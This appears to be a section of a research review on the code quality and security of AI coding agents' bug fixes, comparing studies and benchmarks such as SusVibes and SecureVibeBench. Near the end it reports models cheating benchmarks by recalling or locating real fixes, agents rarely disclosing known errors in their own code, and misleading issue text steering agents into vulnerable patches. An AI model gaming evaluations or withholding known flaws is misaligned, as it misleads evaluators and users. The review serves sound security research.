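The July 2026 study avoids several of these weaknesses. It compares an earlier and a later model from each of two companies, all running in the same agent program, SWE-agent, with a prompt that asked them only to fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 108 of the 300 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 133, while DeepSeek R1 passed 79 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed 133. Sun and colleagues limited spending to $0.50 per task, which may have cut off work on harder tasks.

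Comparing all of one model's passing patches with all of another's can mislead, because the models solved different tasks. On the 71 issues that both Sonnet 4 and the newer Opus 4.6 solved, Opus's patches were slightly slower. Across all passing patches, Opus's took an average of 10.2 seconds of CPU time and Sonnet's took 17.9, but these averages cover different mixes of test suites. Django accounts for 57 of the 71 shared issues, while SymPy accounts for half of the 62 that only Opus solved.

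Sun and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the issues that both models from a company had solved:

| | Opus 4.6 against Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 against R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared issues | 71 | 56 |
| Issues with a different CodeQL result | 5 | 4 |
| Issues with a different Code Health result | 10 | 11 |
| Median difference in CPU time | +0.048 s | −0.020 s |
| Median difference in peak memory | +4.5 MiB | +0.5 MiB |

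The differences in CPU time are tiny. Opus's extra 0.048 seconds amount to 0.7%, while repeated runs of the same patch typically varied by more than 1%. The DeepSeek difference was not statistically significant.

Opus's patches used about 2% more memory, and the difference is highly significant because it appeared in nearly every shared issue. However, it is doubtful that the code caused it. The median Opus patch changed three lines and the median Sonnet patch six, and there is no obvious reason why dozens of unrelated three-line fixes should each need a few more megabytes. Sun and colleagues reused existing patches for the models that both studies share, including Sonnet 4, and generated new ones for the rest. A small difference between batches of measurements could produce such a consistent gap. They note that the memory differences are close to the variation between runs and may not matter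 in practice.

### Why so few differences can't prove the models equal

For 66 of the 71 issues that both Claude models solved, CodeQL found the same net change in both patches. The statistical test excludes these ties and measures whether the other five pairs favour one model more than chance would explain. Even if all five favoured the same model, the result would not be significant, because five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With DeepSeek's four pairs, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.13.

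The CodeQL comparison therefore could not have found a significant difference, whatever code the models wrote. Sun and colleagues point this out and warn against reading their *p*-value of 1.000 as proof that the models are equal.

The ties limit how large a difference there could be between the two Claude models. CodeQL found a difference on 7% of their 71 shared issues, and with a sample of that size the true share is probably between 2% and 16%. One model may be better on those few issues, but CodeQL found no difference on the rest.

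Code Health provided slightly more usable data. The Claude models differed on ten issues, and the results leaned clearly towards Opus, with a correlation of 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that every pair favours the newer model. Ten pairs would have been enough to reach significance if they had all agreed, but they did not, and the *p*-value was 0.504 after correction for multiple tests. For DeepSeek the correlation was 0.03. Opus 4.6 may write slightly more maintainable fixes than Sonnet 4, and a larger sample could settle it. Even if it does, the reason might not be its later release, because Opus is also the larger and more expensive kind of Claude model.

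The comparison also leaves out the patches that account for the newer models' higher scores. Opus solved 62 issues that Sonnet did not, and V3.2 solved 77 that R1 did not. If newer models write worse code on tasks they can barely solve, a comparison limited to shared issues would not show it.

### How common are regressions in small bug fixes?

Between 72% and 94% of all passing patches were neutral, depending on the model and the tool. Fewer than 2.5% were improvements. CodeQL classified 5.3% to 14.8% as regressions, from seven of 133 patches for the best model to 16 of 108 for the worst. CodeScene's regression rates were higher, at 15.8% to 26.3%.

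Sun and colleagues also ran both tools on the reference patches for the 194 issues that at least one model had solved. CodeScene classified 19.6% of these human fixes as regressions, within the models' range. CodeQL classified 50.5% as regressions, more than three times the rate of the worst model.

These figures suggest that when an agent makes a small fix to a mature Python project and the fix passes its tests, a static tool will report some net deterioration in perhaps 5% to 25% of cases. Nobody checked the findings by hand, so it is unknown how many are real problems. The tools also miss problems, and few of the bugs being fixed involved security. For three of the four models, patches that changed more lines were more likely to lower Code Health, so the rate may well be higher for whole features.

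CodeQL's result for the reference patches is hard to explain. Human developers often tidy the surrounding code, but that wouldn't explain it, because moving an existing warning adds nothing to the net count. On the 17 issues in the earlier experiment, the reference patches added fewer than three lines on average, yet CodeQL reported about two findings per issue, all from the rule against unused global variables. The same unexplained warnings could account for the 50.5%. Sun and colleagues say only that the two tools measure different properties, which is true but doesn't explain why agents' patches would do so much better in CodeQL than the maintainers' own fixes.

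CodeScene's rule about file length probably explains many of the regressions it reports. On the shared issues, that factor got worse in 19.7% of Opus's patches and 25.4% of Sonnet's, which is about as often as CodeScene reports any regression. A tool that counts differently can give the opposite result. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) used another static analyser, SonarQube, on passing SWE-bench patches and divided the number of "code smells" (signs of poor design) by the number of lines. By that measure, most agents and the human developers improved the code. For SWE-agent with Claude 3.5, the ratio fell from 0.0198 to 0.0194. But adding harmless lines also lowers the ratio. If a file has 20 smells in 1,000 lines, ten more clean lines reduce its ratio from 0.0200 to 0.0198 without removing a smell, and could lower its Code Health.

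The results depend on the baseline as much as on the tool. By CodeScene's measure, up to a quarter of the agents' patches are regressions from the old code, but the maintainers' fixes do about as badly. By CodeQL's measure, the agents do much better than the maintainers. Similar overall rates do not show that agents and humans worsen the code on the same issues, because an agent could do avoidable damage on one issue and do better than the human on another. Sun and colleagues compared the models with each other issue by issue but did not compare them with the reference patches in this way, so their totals could hide avoidable damage.

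*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compares each patch with its reference fix. If the patched file has *d* more units of cyclomatic complexity than the reference version, its maintainability score is e^(−0.15*d*), so one extra decision point gives 0.86 and five give 0.47. A patched file that is no more complex than the reference version scores 1, even if it is much more complex than the old code. The security score works the same way with a static analyser's findings. If the agent's patch and the reference fix each introduce one new warning, the agent's patch scores 1.

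## How often do agents' bug fixes add security vulnerabilities?

Agents rarely add a vulnerability when they fix an ordinary bug, according to the largest study of the question. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) ran static analysers on patches for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues. In a later version, *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, they also inspected the suspicious patches by hand. Four agents attempted the benchmark's 2,294 test issues, and each added confirmed vulnerabilities in its patches for 2 to 11 of them. These counts include patches that failed the tests.

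### From 1,440 findings to 135 vulnerabilities

The largest comparison in the study involves a model working without an agent program. Sajadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, all 21,294 issues in SWE-bench's test and training sets. The training set has about 19,000 issues from 37 Python projects. Llama received the text of each issue and the files that the developers had changed to fix it, and it returned complete new versions of those files in one answer. Sajadi and colleagues compared its patches with the developers' merged fixes.

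They looked for vulnerabilities in three steps:

1. They saved every changed file as it was before and after the patch, and ran three static analysers on both versions. Bandit looks for risky constructions in Python code, Semgrep matches code against a library of rules, and CodeQL can also trace how data flows through a program. Only findings that were new after the patch counted.
2. They kept a file only if at least two of the three tools had reported a vulnerability in it.
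3. A reviewer inspected what was left and rejected the false alarms, assuming that an attacker controls the input to the code.

| | Llama 3.3 | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit findings | 1,055 | 1,348 |
| Semgrep findings | 323 | 9 |
| CodeQL findings | 62 | 41 |
| All findings | 1,440 | 1,398 |
| Left after the two-tool rule | 185 | 17 |
| Confirmed by hand | 135 | 12 |

Llama and the developers had almost the same number of unfiltered findings, but Llama had eleven times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. The CodeQL counts that Sun and colleagues reported are also unfiltered, so they are a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities the patches they cover contain.

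Nearly all of the difference appeared at the second step, the two-tool rule, which kept about one in eight of Llama's findings but only about one in eighty of the developers'. Bandit reported almost all of the developers' findings, and the rule removed any finding that only Bandit reported. Semgrep and CodeQL together reported only 50 findings in the developers' code, so at most 50 of the developers' files could have reached the reviewer, however many of Bandit's 1,348 findings were real. The reviewer upheld similar shares of the remaining findings, 73% for Llama and 71% for the developers.

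Sajadi and colleagues checked what the rule misses by inspecting 60 discarded findings, 20 from each tool. Six pointed to insecure code that the patch had added, and four of those were in developers' patches. As they acknowledge, the sample is too small and unrepresentative to estimate the total. But the rule discarded well over a thousand findings each for Llama and the developers. If one in ten of those were real, Llama would have about 260 vulnerabilities and the developers about 150, and the elevenfold difference would shrink to less than twofold. The study is good evidence that Llama adds more vulnerabilities of the kind that two tools can detect, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

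Llama and the developers both rarely added vulnerabilities. Llama's 135 came from 131 issues, or about one issue in 160, while the developers added them on roughly one issue in 1,800. The ratio between the two rates also depends on the projects. On the 2,294 test issues alone, Llama added nine confirmed vulnerabilities and the developers added two. That is about 4.5 times as many, but with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

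### A password check and a hand-written query

More than half of Llama's confirmed vulnerabilities (79) involved command injection, the weakness in the contributors page. Another 39 involved eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program executes text from outside as Python code. In one issue from Qiskit, a quantum computing library, Llama used Python's `eval` to interpret user-supplied strings, while the developers' code strictly sanitised them. Insecure deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker may have prepared, occurred 17 times.

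A less common case concerned passwords. A well-designed site stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can turn back into the original. Somebody who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, so schemes such as Argon2 make hashing slow on purpose. One issue asked for better password hashing in a project that already used Argon2. Llama did not upgrade the existing scheme but wrote a new one based on SHA-256, and its function for checking a password ended like this:

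```python
return hashlib.md5(data).hexdigest() == encoded_2['hash']
```

MD5 and SHA-256 are fast to compute, so a thief with an ordinary graphics card can try billions of guesses a second. A test that logs in once with the right password and once with a wrong one would not reveal this, because guessing speed doesn't affect which password the function accepts.

Weak cryptography is also a common source of false alarms, because some uses are harmless, such as naming a cached file with MD5. The 2025 version of the study, which relied on the two-tool rule alone, listed 12 cases of weak cryptography (CWE-327) in Llama's patches. Three of them remained after the manual inspection.

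The other example comes from OpenHands, an agent that can edit files, run commands and write its own scripts. In Django, a site's developers can declare a rule such as "no two users may have the same name, ignoring capitals". The issue reported that if the rule also specified a sort order, Django put the word `DESC` in the wrong part of the database query and the form crashed. Django's developers removed the sort order before building the query. OpenHands stopped using Django's query builder for this check and assembled the query as text:

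```python
# Django's developers
if isinstance(expr, OrderBy):
    expr = expr.expression

# OpenHands
conditions.append(f"{qn(field_name)} = %s")
```

The database fills in the `%s` placeholder safely, so a visitor can't inject commands through the name they type into the form. But the code inserts the column name from `field_name` directly into the query text. Bandit and Semgrep both reported SQL injection (CWE-89), and Sajadi and colleagues explain that a column name containing database commands could alter the query.

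An attacker probably couldn't exploit this on a typical site, because column names in Django normally come from the site's own source code rather than from visitors. The patch counts as vulnerable because the reviewer assumed that an attacker controls the input. That assumption is reasonable for a library, whose developers can't know how people will use it, but it raises the counts by including some vulnerabilities that would be hard to reach in practice. The two-tool rule lowers the counts. Only one reviewer did the manual step, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

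### Four agents on the same 2,294 issues

Sajadi and colleagues used agent patches that the agents' developers had published. These patches exist only for the test issues. They also ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, without an agent program.

| | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
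| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | 2 | at most 2 | at most 0.09% |

OpenHands added 44 vulnerabilities and the developers added 2, but 35 of the 44 came from three issues. Counted by issue, OpenHands added vulnerabilities in 11 and the developers in 2. If both were equally likely to add a vulnerability, a split at least this uneven would occur only about one time in fifty, so OpenHands was probably worse than the developers. The other agents' counts are too close to the developers' to show a difference.

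Manual inspection changed the vulnerability count more for OpenHands than for Llama. The two-tool rule had left 195 vulnerabilities in OpenHands' patches on 2,294 issues, more than the 185 in Llama's on 21,294. Of the 195, 12 were in test files and 35 in scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug and not deleted. Excluding these reduced the total to 148, and manual inspection then reduced it to 44.

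Some OpenHands patches were enormous. The largest, for a Django issue, was more than 500,000 lines long. In the 2025 version, Sajadi and colleagues suggested that the agent had got into loops in which it rewrote core parts of the software. But a model would have to write millions of words to produce that many lines itself. More likely, a command copied or generated most of the files and the agent failed to delete them before submitting. Vulnerabilities in such files would reveal little about how the model writes code, but merging the patch would still add them to the project.

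OpenHands and AutoCodeRover both ran the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model can't explain why OpenHands added vulnerabilities on 11 issues and AutoCodeRover on three. The 2025 version of the paper attributed the difference to OpenHands's greater autonomy. The later version withdraws that explanation because the agents differ in many other ways and the study did not isolate the effect of autonomy.

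Sajadi and colleagues also report that no agent added the same type of vulnerability as the developers in the same file for the same issue. They take this as a sign that agents bring new risks and do not merely repeat human mistakes. However, the developers added only two vulnerabilities on the test issues, so an agent with exactly the same weaknesses could still have produced no match.

### Which patches and issues were riskier?

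Vulnerable patches changed more files on average than patches overall. Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files, compared with 1.25 for all its patches. The averages were 5.75 and 3.02 for SWE-agent, and 344 and 11 for OpenHands. The other two agents and GPT-5.4 nano showed the same pattern, but each produced only two or three vulnerable patches.

A patch that changes many files has more places for a mistake. It also gives the analysers more places to report a problem, so two of them are more likely to flag the same file. Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the correlation. The manual inspection can't correct for it because the reviewer only saw files that the tools had selected.

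The number of generated lines does not reliably indicate whether a patch is vulnerable. Llama's vulnerable patches contained more lines than average in the 2025 version (107 compared with 82) but fewer in the later version (1,741 compared with 2,218). The later counts are much larger, probably because they include whole files, which Llama had to return in full. Cyclomatic complexity did not differ significantly between Llama's vulnerable patches and the rest. The project's size and number of contributors did not correlate with the number of vulnerabilities.

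Vague bug reports may lead a model to add vulnerabilities by making it guess what the code should do, but Sajadi and colleagues did not collect the data needed to test this. Of the 101 reports on which Llama added a vulnerability, 96% described what went wrong, 65% gave steps to reproduce it, and only 40% stated what should have happened. They labelled these features by hand, and only for the vulnerable cases. Bug reports often leave out the expected behaviour, so 40% could be typical of all the issues.

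Sajadi and colleagues could compare issues with vulnerable patches to all issues on whether they contained code, because a program can detect code snippets automatically. About 47% of the issues with a vulnerable Llama patch contained a snippet, compared with 59% of all issues. Issues without code were about 1.6 times as likely to lead to a vulnerability, or roughly eight in a thousand compared with five. This association is modest, but Sajadi and colleagues are too dismissive in calling it negligible. They base that on the phi coefficient, a standard measure of an association's strength, which is only 0.017 here. Phi stays small whenever the outcome is rare, and it would have been only about 0.09 even if every vulnerable patch had come from an issue without code. The association may also have some other cause, such as the kinds of projects whose users include code in their reports.

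Two other results are evidence against vague bug reports being the main cause. All six bug reports for which OpenHands added vulnerabilities described the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem. OpenAI's screeners rejected about half of the test set's issues for SWE-bench Verified, partly for vagueness. Those issues account for five of Llama's nine vulnerabilities on the test set, about as many as would be expected by chance.

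Insecure existing code may also raise the risk. Agents read project files before they write anything, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that current agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. Some of the evidence comes from places in real C and C++ projects where memory-safety vulnerabilities had occurred. The agents in those experiments had to write new code, so it is unclear how strongly the effect applies to small fixes. If it does apply, tests on mature projects such as Django and SymPy would make agents look safer than they are in a typical company's code.

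### Did the vulnerable patches pass?

At most 1.6% of OpenHands' passing patches were vulnerable, compared with at most 0.5% for AutoCodeRover and 0.4% for HoneyComb. Sajadi and colleagues don't report how many of the vulnerable patches passed the tests, so these limits assume that all of them did. OpenHands, for example, resolved 29.4% of the test issues, which is about 674 passing patches, and produced 11 vulnerable patches.

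The true rates are probably lower. If vulnerable patches passed as often as the others, about three of OpenHands's 11 vulnerable patches would have passed, and the rate among passing patches would be about 0.5%, the same as among all patches. A vulnerability doesn't by itself make a patch fail its tests, but several of the vulnerable OpenHands patches changed hundreds of files, and a patch that large can fail for many other reasons.

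*Evaluating Software Development Agents* examined only passing patches, more than 1,600 from ten agents from 2024. SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities in the patched files, but it also reported none in the same files before the patches or in the developers' versions. The result may therefore owe more to what the tool can detect than to how well the agents worked. Sajadi and colleagues used other tools and confirmed a few vulnerabilities in a set of patches that overlaps with this one in time and benchmark.

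### Newer agents

All four agents in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5.4 nano is newer, but it is a small model that worked without tools, so its three vulnerabilities are a poor guide to what a leading agent would do today.

The July 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues is closer to current practice because it covers passing patches by Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Their CodeQL scans included security rules, but few of these were among the most frequent findings. They attribute this to the tasks and warn against concluding that the models write secure code. The sample of 133 passing patches from each of these models is also too small to measure a rare problem. If one patch in 200 had a vulnerability, there would be about an even chance of finding none in 133.

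*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined a larger sample from real projects. It covered 1,210 bug fixes that five agents had proposed and Python projects had merged, most of them by OpenAI's Codex. SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities and 83 "security hotspots", its term for sensitive code that a person should review. It rated seven of the hotspots as high risk and 59 as low. Most of the 83 concerned encryption, weak cryptography or directories that any user can write to. The study had no human comparison group, and Cynthia and colleagues note that the free edition of SonarQube may not reflect the real risk. Reviewers may also have removed vulnerabilities before the merge, so the result can't show how often agents propose them.

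*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied accepted and rejected pull requests by agents that nobody had commented on. In 98.5% of them, the number of vulnerabilities in the project stayed the same. An unchanged total can still include vulnerabilities that were added and others that were fixed. CWE-706, a weakness in which a program resolves a name to the wrong resource, was reported as introduced in 1.21% of the pull requests and as fixed in 1.10%. These rates may be close because some pull requests moved code and so changed the location of existing findings, as happened with CodeQL in the work of Sun and colleagues.

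*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agents' commits with human developers' in 182 real projects and found a small difference. The study ran Semgrep before and after each commit from May 2025 to May 2026. For the same number of changed lines, agents' commits added 1.14 times as many security findings as human ones, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. The comparison includes new features as well as bug fixes, and some of the "human" commits probably contain unlabeled AI-written code, which would make the difference look smaller.

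Semgrep is also the tool that reported 36 times as many findings for Llama as for the developers. Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.14 is far lower, partly because they adjust for the amount of code and study only merged work, but newer agents may also be more careful than Llama 3.3 was. Nobody checked Xia and Miller's findings by hand. Equal numbers of findings concealed a large difference in confirmed vulnerabilities between Llama and the developers, so 1.14 could be far from the true ratio in either direction.

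Most of these low rates come from tasks in which security hardly matters. A fix to how SymPy simplifies equations gives an agent little opportunity to expose a password or a database. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) confirmed hidden vulnerabilities in 170 of 1,030 runs on security-focused tasks, about one in six. However, all the agents in that study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model.

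## How often is passing code insecure when the task itself involves security?

On tasks where a human developer once made a security mistake, usually between half and four fifths of the agents' solutions that pass the functional tests are insecure. On the ordinary bug fixes that Sajadi and colleagues studied, even the worst agent's rate was at most 1.6%.

### A feature with a known trap

Three benchmarks share the same basic design. Their builders take a real project with a known vulnerability and return it to a state without the code that contained the vulnerability. They ask an agent to write the missing code from a description that says what it should do but doesn't mention the danger. Hidden functional tests then check the requested behaviour, and separate security tests check whether the agent has reintroduced the vulnerability.

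Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes in this way. They started with about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes and kept Python fixes that had also changed the project's tests, since those tests usually check for the vulnerability. They turned each fix into a task in three steps:

1. They went back to the version just before the fix, which still contained the vulnerability.
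2. One agent deleted the whole feature around it. Another wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, with instructions not to mention security.
3. They checked the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

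This left 186 tasks from 100 projects, covering 79 CWE types. The reference solutions average 175 lines.

One task comes from aiohttp-session, a library that websites use to keep visitors logged in. A site can set a maximum age for these sessions, so that a stolen login cookie soon stops working. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in SWE-agent, wrote code that read the maximum age and each session's creation time but never compared them, so a thief could still log in with a cookie copied months earlier. The code would still pass a test that stores something in a new session and reads it back.

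### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent passed the functional tests on 106 of the 186 SusVibes tasks (57.0%), and 22 of those solutions also passed the security tests. About 79% of the functionally correct solutions were therefore insecure, and 11.8% of all tasks had a solution that was both correct and secure.

The 11.8% reflects two kinds of failure, insecure code and code that doesn't work. The 79.3% is the risk for a user who accepts code because it passes its tests, so it is the relevant rate for hidden regressions. Commentators sometimes confuse the two kinds of rate. Hyrax (2026) reported that agents implemented 61% of the features in an earlier version of the benchmark, and mistakenly added that only 10.5% "of those" were secure. The 10.5% was the share of all tasks, which means about 17% of the working features were secure.

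These are the results for the four models in SWE-agent:

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Insecure among passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 65% |

Zhao and colleagues also ran the models in OpenHands and Claude Code. Across all twelve combinations, between about 60% and 86% of the passing solutions were insecure.

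When Zhao and colleagues compared the four models on tasks that all of them had solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% to 22.0% for the others. But Gemini 2.5 Pro may look safer only because it solved fewer tasks. It never solved more than 37 in any agent program, so its lead could come from three or four solutions in each program.

### Naming the weakness barely helped

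The prompt in these runs told the agents to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, but most of their working code was still insecure.

Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. The first required the agent to start by choosing the relevant weaknesses from a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark. This raised the share of tasks on which it passed both the functional and security tests from 11.8% to 14.5%, but lowered the share on which it passed the functional tests from 57.0% to 50.0%. The second prompt named the correct CWE type for each task. With this prompt, the agent passed both sets of tests on 15.1% of tasks and the functional tests on 55.4%, so about 73% of the solutions that passed the functional tests were still insecure.

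The gains of five and six tasks could be mostly chance. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks, and recommends allowing for an error of two to three percentage points. The seven-point drop in working solutions is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from a single comparison.

### Going back to the original mistake

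SusVibes tasks start from the project as it was just before the fix, which may be years after a developer introduced the vulnerability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, instead started each task just before the developer introduced the vulnerability. They took a program that triggers the vulnerability and ran it on earlier versions of the project to find the commit at which it began to work. The agent receives the project as it was before that commit and a description of what the developer was trying to add.

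The resulting 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects and concern memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues first checked whether the agent's code gave the same results as the developer's on the project's tests. They then labeled each correct solution "vulnerable" if the old trigger still worked, "suspicious" if it didn't but Semgrep reported something new, and "secure" otherwise.

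SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 23.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. It solved 46.7% correctly, so about half of its correct solutions were vulnerable or suspicious. That share is slightly too high because some suspicious solutions are harmless, but suspicious solutions made up only about 5% of all attempts. Chen and colleagues inspected 120 flagged programs by hand and judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% safe.

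The human developer wrote vulnerable code on all of these tasks and would score zero, as would the original code behind the SusVibes tasks. These benchmarks deliberately include only tasks on which a person failed, so they can't show that agents are less careful than people. A fair comparison would need other developers to attempt the same tasks without knowing about the security risk.

### Six newer models on 450 tasks

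*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which the agent has to fill in the missing functions, write the missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines. The security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack works.

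Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests from an earlier collection because some only searched the source code for certain words. To check the new tests, they added the official fix to the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect on a program. They dropped any task where this still-vulnerable code passed the security tests.

They then ran all the tasks without mentioning security, and reran them on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

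| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Insecure among passing | Insecure among passing, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 73% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | not tested |

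Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions. It ranked in the middle of the models tested, so there is no obvious sign that this gave it an advantage.

The reminder helped much more here than the stronger hints did in SusVibes, and it hardly changed how many solutions worked. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of all tasks with a correct and secure solution rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one percentage point.

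### Which mistakes do the models avoid?

The models did best on memory safety, where 44% of their working solutions were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that preventing memory errors is often part of writing good code. A programmer who loops over a list that may be empty will normally check for that, even if they aren't thinking about attackers.

The models differed more on a task from a Java application that attaches storage devices by running the system command `mount`. The specification did not say how to run the command. Four models passed the arguments as a list, which is safe. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into a single string for the shell to run, which allows command injection, as on the contributors page. All six solutions passed the functional tests.

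Models almost never protected code when the protection depended on a rule the specification left out. They produced correct and secure solutions in 2.4% of attempts on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch something it shouldn't, and in 0.7% of attempts on tasks about exposing private information.

One of these tasks comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own computer or server. It can load a list of models from an address a user supplies. If the address begins with `file://`, LocalAI reads a file from its own disk. All six models wrote code that would read any file the address named. The security tests used GPT-5.6-Sol's version to retrieve the program's environment variables, where people often keep passwords, and `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's accounts. The project's own fix allows only files inside the models folder.

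Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents mostly write secure code as a by-product of writing good code, possibly because developers train them mainly to pass tests. An agent's own tests can also miss security problems. On a task that required reading uploaded settings files, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a problem with corrupted files. None of the checks included a malicious file, and its code let an uploaded file create objects of any type on the server. The hidden security tests used this flaw to write files to the server's disk.

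Writing more of the project did not make the models less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol passed both sets of tests on 20.0% of the single-function tasks and 30.7% of the largest ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that a gap in existing code encourages a model to recreate the vulnerable original, while a larger task lets it choose a safer design. In SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 15.4% on tasks with one file to 3.0% on those with more than two. Wu and colleagues' comparison is the better test of size alone because they used the same vulnerabilities at every size, while the SusVibes tasks had different ones.

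### Are newer models safer?

In SecureVibeBench, newer models solved more tasks both correctly and securely. Averaged over the agent programs, the rate rose from 7.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 17.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.0% for GPT-4.1 to 13.3% for GPT-5. Chen and colleagues report that in SWE-agent and OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 40% of the tasks correctly, but only about 9% both correctly and securely. More than three quarters of its correct solutions therefore had a security problem, compared with about half for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent.

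Google's models did not show the same progress on SusVibes. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 65% of each model's working solutions were insecure. With OpenHands, the insecure share rose from about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, repeated some of the original SusVibes runs and then tested newer agents, using the earlier version with 200 tasks. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent passed the functional tests on 55.0% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 7.5%, so 86% of its working solutions were insecure. Hyrax reported that by June 2026 the best combination on the company's leaderboard was the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5, which passed the functional tests on 84.9% of the tasks and both sets on 24.0%, so 72% of its working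 solutions were insecure. The newer agent produced three times as many secure solutions because it solved more tasks and a larger share of its working code was secure.

Some of that improvement may come from memory. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, Not Reasoning*, found that several newer models scored too high because they recalled the project's real fix from training or found traces of it in their working folder. Hyrax reports confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks, including 33 with recalled fixes. Memory can also lower a score. In the failed attempts that Wu and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability.

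When given a security reminder, Claude Sonnet 4 still wrote insecure code in 79% of its passing solutions on SusVibes, while GPT-5.6-Sol's rate with a reminder was 47%. Claude Fable 5's rate on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, without a reminder, was 72%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the better new models have improved more at writing secure code when reminded than when unprompted.

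### When the surrounding code is insecure

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* describes an experiment that changed only the code around a task. Researchers at ETH Zurich chose 20 places in C and C++ projects where a memory error had occurred and removed the code there. For each place, they prepared two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. Each agent attempted each version five times.

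GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the original error in 91% of its attempts with the secure version and 42% with the insecure version. All five models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse with the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points. A general security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rates to 100% and 68%, which reduced the difference to 32 points. The researchers required only that the project compile and did not run functional tests, so these rates can't be compared with those from the benchmarks. The difference between the two versions is still good evidence because the task was the same.

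The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need the existing code. In 96 further tasks, agents wrote small web services in a folder that already contained unrelated services. Insecure existing services lowered the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks for bugs, the models identified the exact error in 69.9% of cases. They had rarely mentioned these errors when they submitted the code. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate review step might therefore catch many of these errors. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so it is unclear how often the models would wrongly report errors in sound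 code.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* that misleading text in an issue can also lead agents to write vulnerable patches that pass every test.

### When the task is to write secure code

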